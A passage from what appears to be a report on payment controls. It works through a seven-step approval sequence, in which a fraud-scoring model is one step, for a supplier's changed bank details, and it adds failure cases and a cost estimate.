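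An organisation could therefore often count an AI as an approver without breaking these rules, but the evidence so far better supports adding an AI to two human approvers than replacing one of them. An organisation that wants to save an approver's time could sensibly start with small recurring payments to accounts it has used for years. Payments to a newly changed account should still need two human approvers.

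### A worked example: the salt company changes banks

Suppose the city receives an email from the salt company's real address with new bank details, two days before a $40,000 invoice is due. The workflow below combines the arrangements that seem most useful. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the individual steps are based on experiments in settings other than supplier payments.

| Step | Who sees what | Failure it addresses | Basis |
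|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the request | The clerk sees the email but can't edit the supplier's bank details. The software holds payments to the supplier. | Staff enter the new account before anyone confirms it | Judgement, supported by incidents |
| 2. Score the request | The model sees the documents and the bank's data on the new account, but no staff comments. Its score stays hidden. | The model copies people, or knows only what they know | Experiments with doctors and simulated bank data |
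| 3. Call the supplier | A colleague sees only the supplier's name and an old phone number, and asks for its current account number. The software compares the answer with the email. | Everyone believes the same forged email | Judgement |
| 4. First approval | The approver sees the invoice, order, delivery record and call record, then chooses "pay" or "query". | A green mark discourages checking | Experiments, with mixed results |
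| 5. Second approval | The second approver sees the same records, but not the first decision or the score. | The second approver relies on the first | Experiments on blind checks |
| 6. Compare | The software shows the score and both decisions. Any flag or query goes to a fraud reviewer, and an approver can't withdraw a query alone. | A low score talks someone out of a good suspicion | Judgement, based on one experiment |
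| 7. Audit | Reviewers fully check a random sample of cleared payments. The organisation also plants some test requests. | The model or the approvers get worse without anyone noticing | Simulated audits and experiments with planted targets |

If the email is forged, the salt company's real accounts manager reads out the old account number and the fraud stops at step 3, even if the model and the approvers would have missed it. The caller can't dial the fraudster's number by mistake because the screen doesn't show it. If the caller skips the call, the software has no number to compare, so the hard block stays in place. If the company really has changed banks, it may get its money a day late.

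The workflow would still fail if a dishonest employee at the salt company answered the phone, or if criminals had already replaced the number on file. It also wouldn't catch a fake supplier whose phone number was false from the start. New suppliers need a separate check, using contact details obtained independently of the supplier.

The cost is modest if the organisation uses the full sequence only for changed bank details. Suppose 40 of its 10,000 monthly payments follow such a change, and the extra steps take $50 of staff time per payment. The steps would then cost $2,000 a month, so stopping one $40,000 fraud every 20 months would pay for them. Using all the steps on every payment would cost $500,000 a month, and approvers would soon look for ways around them.
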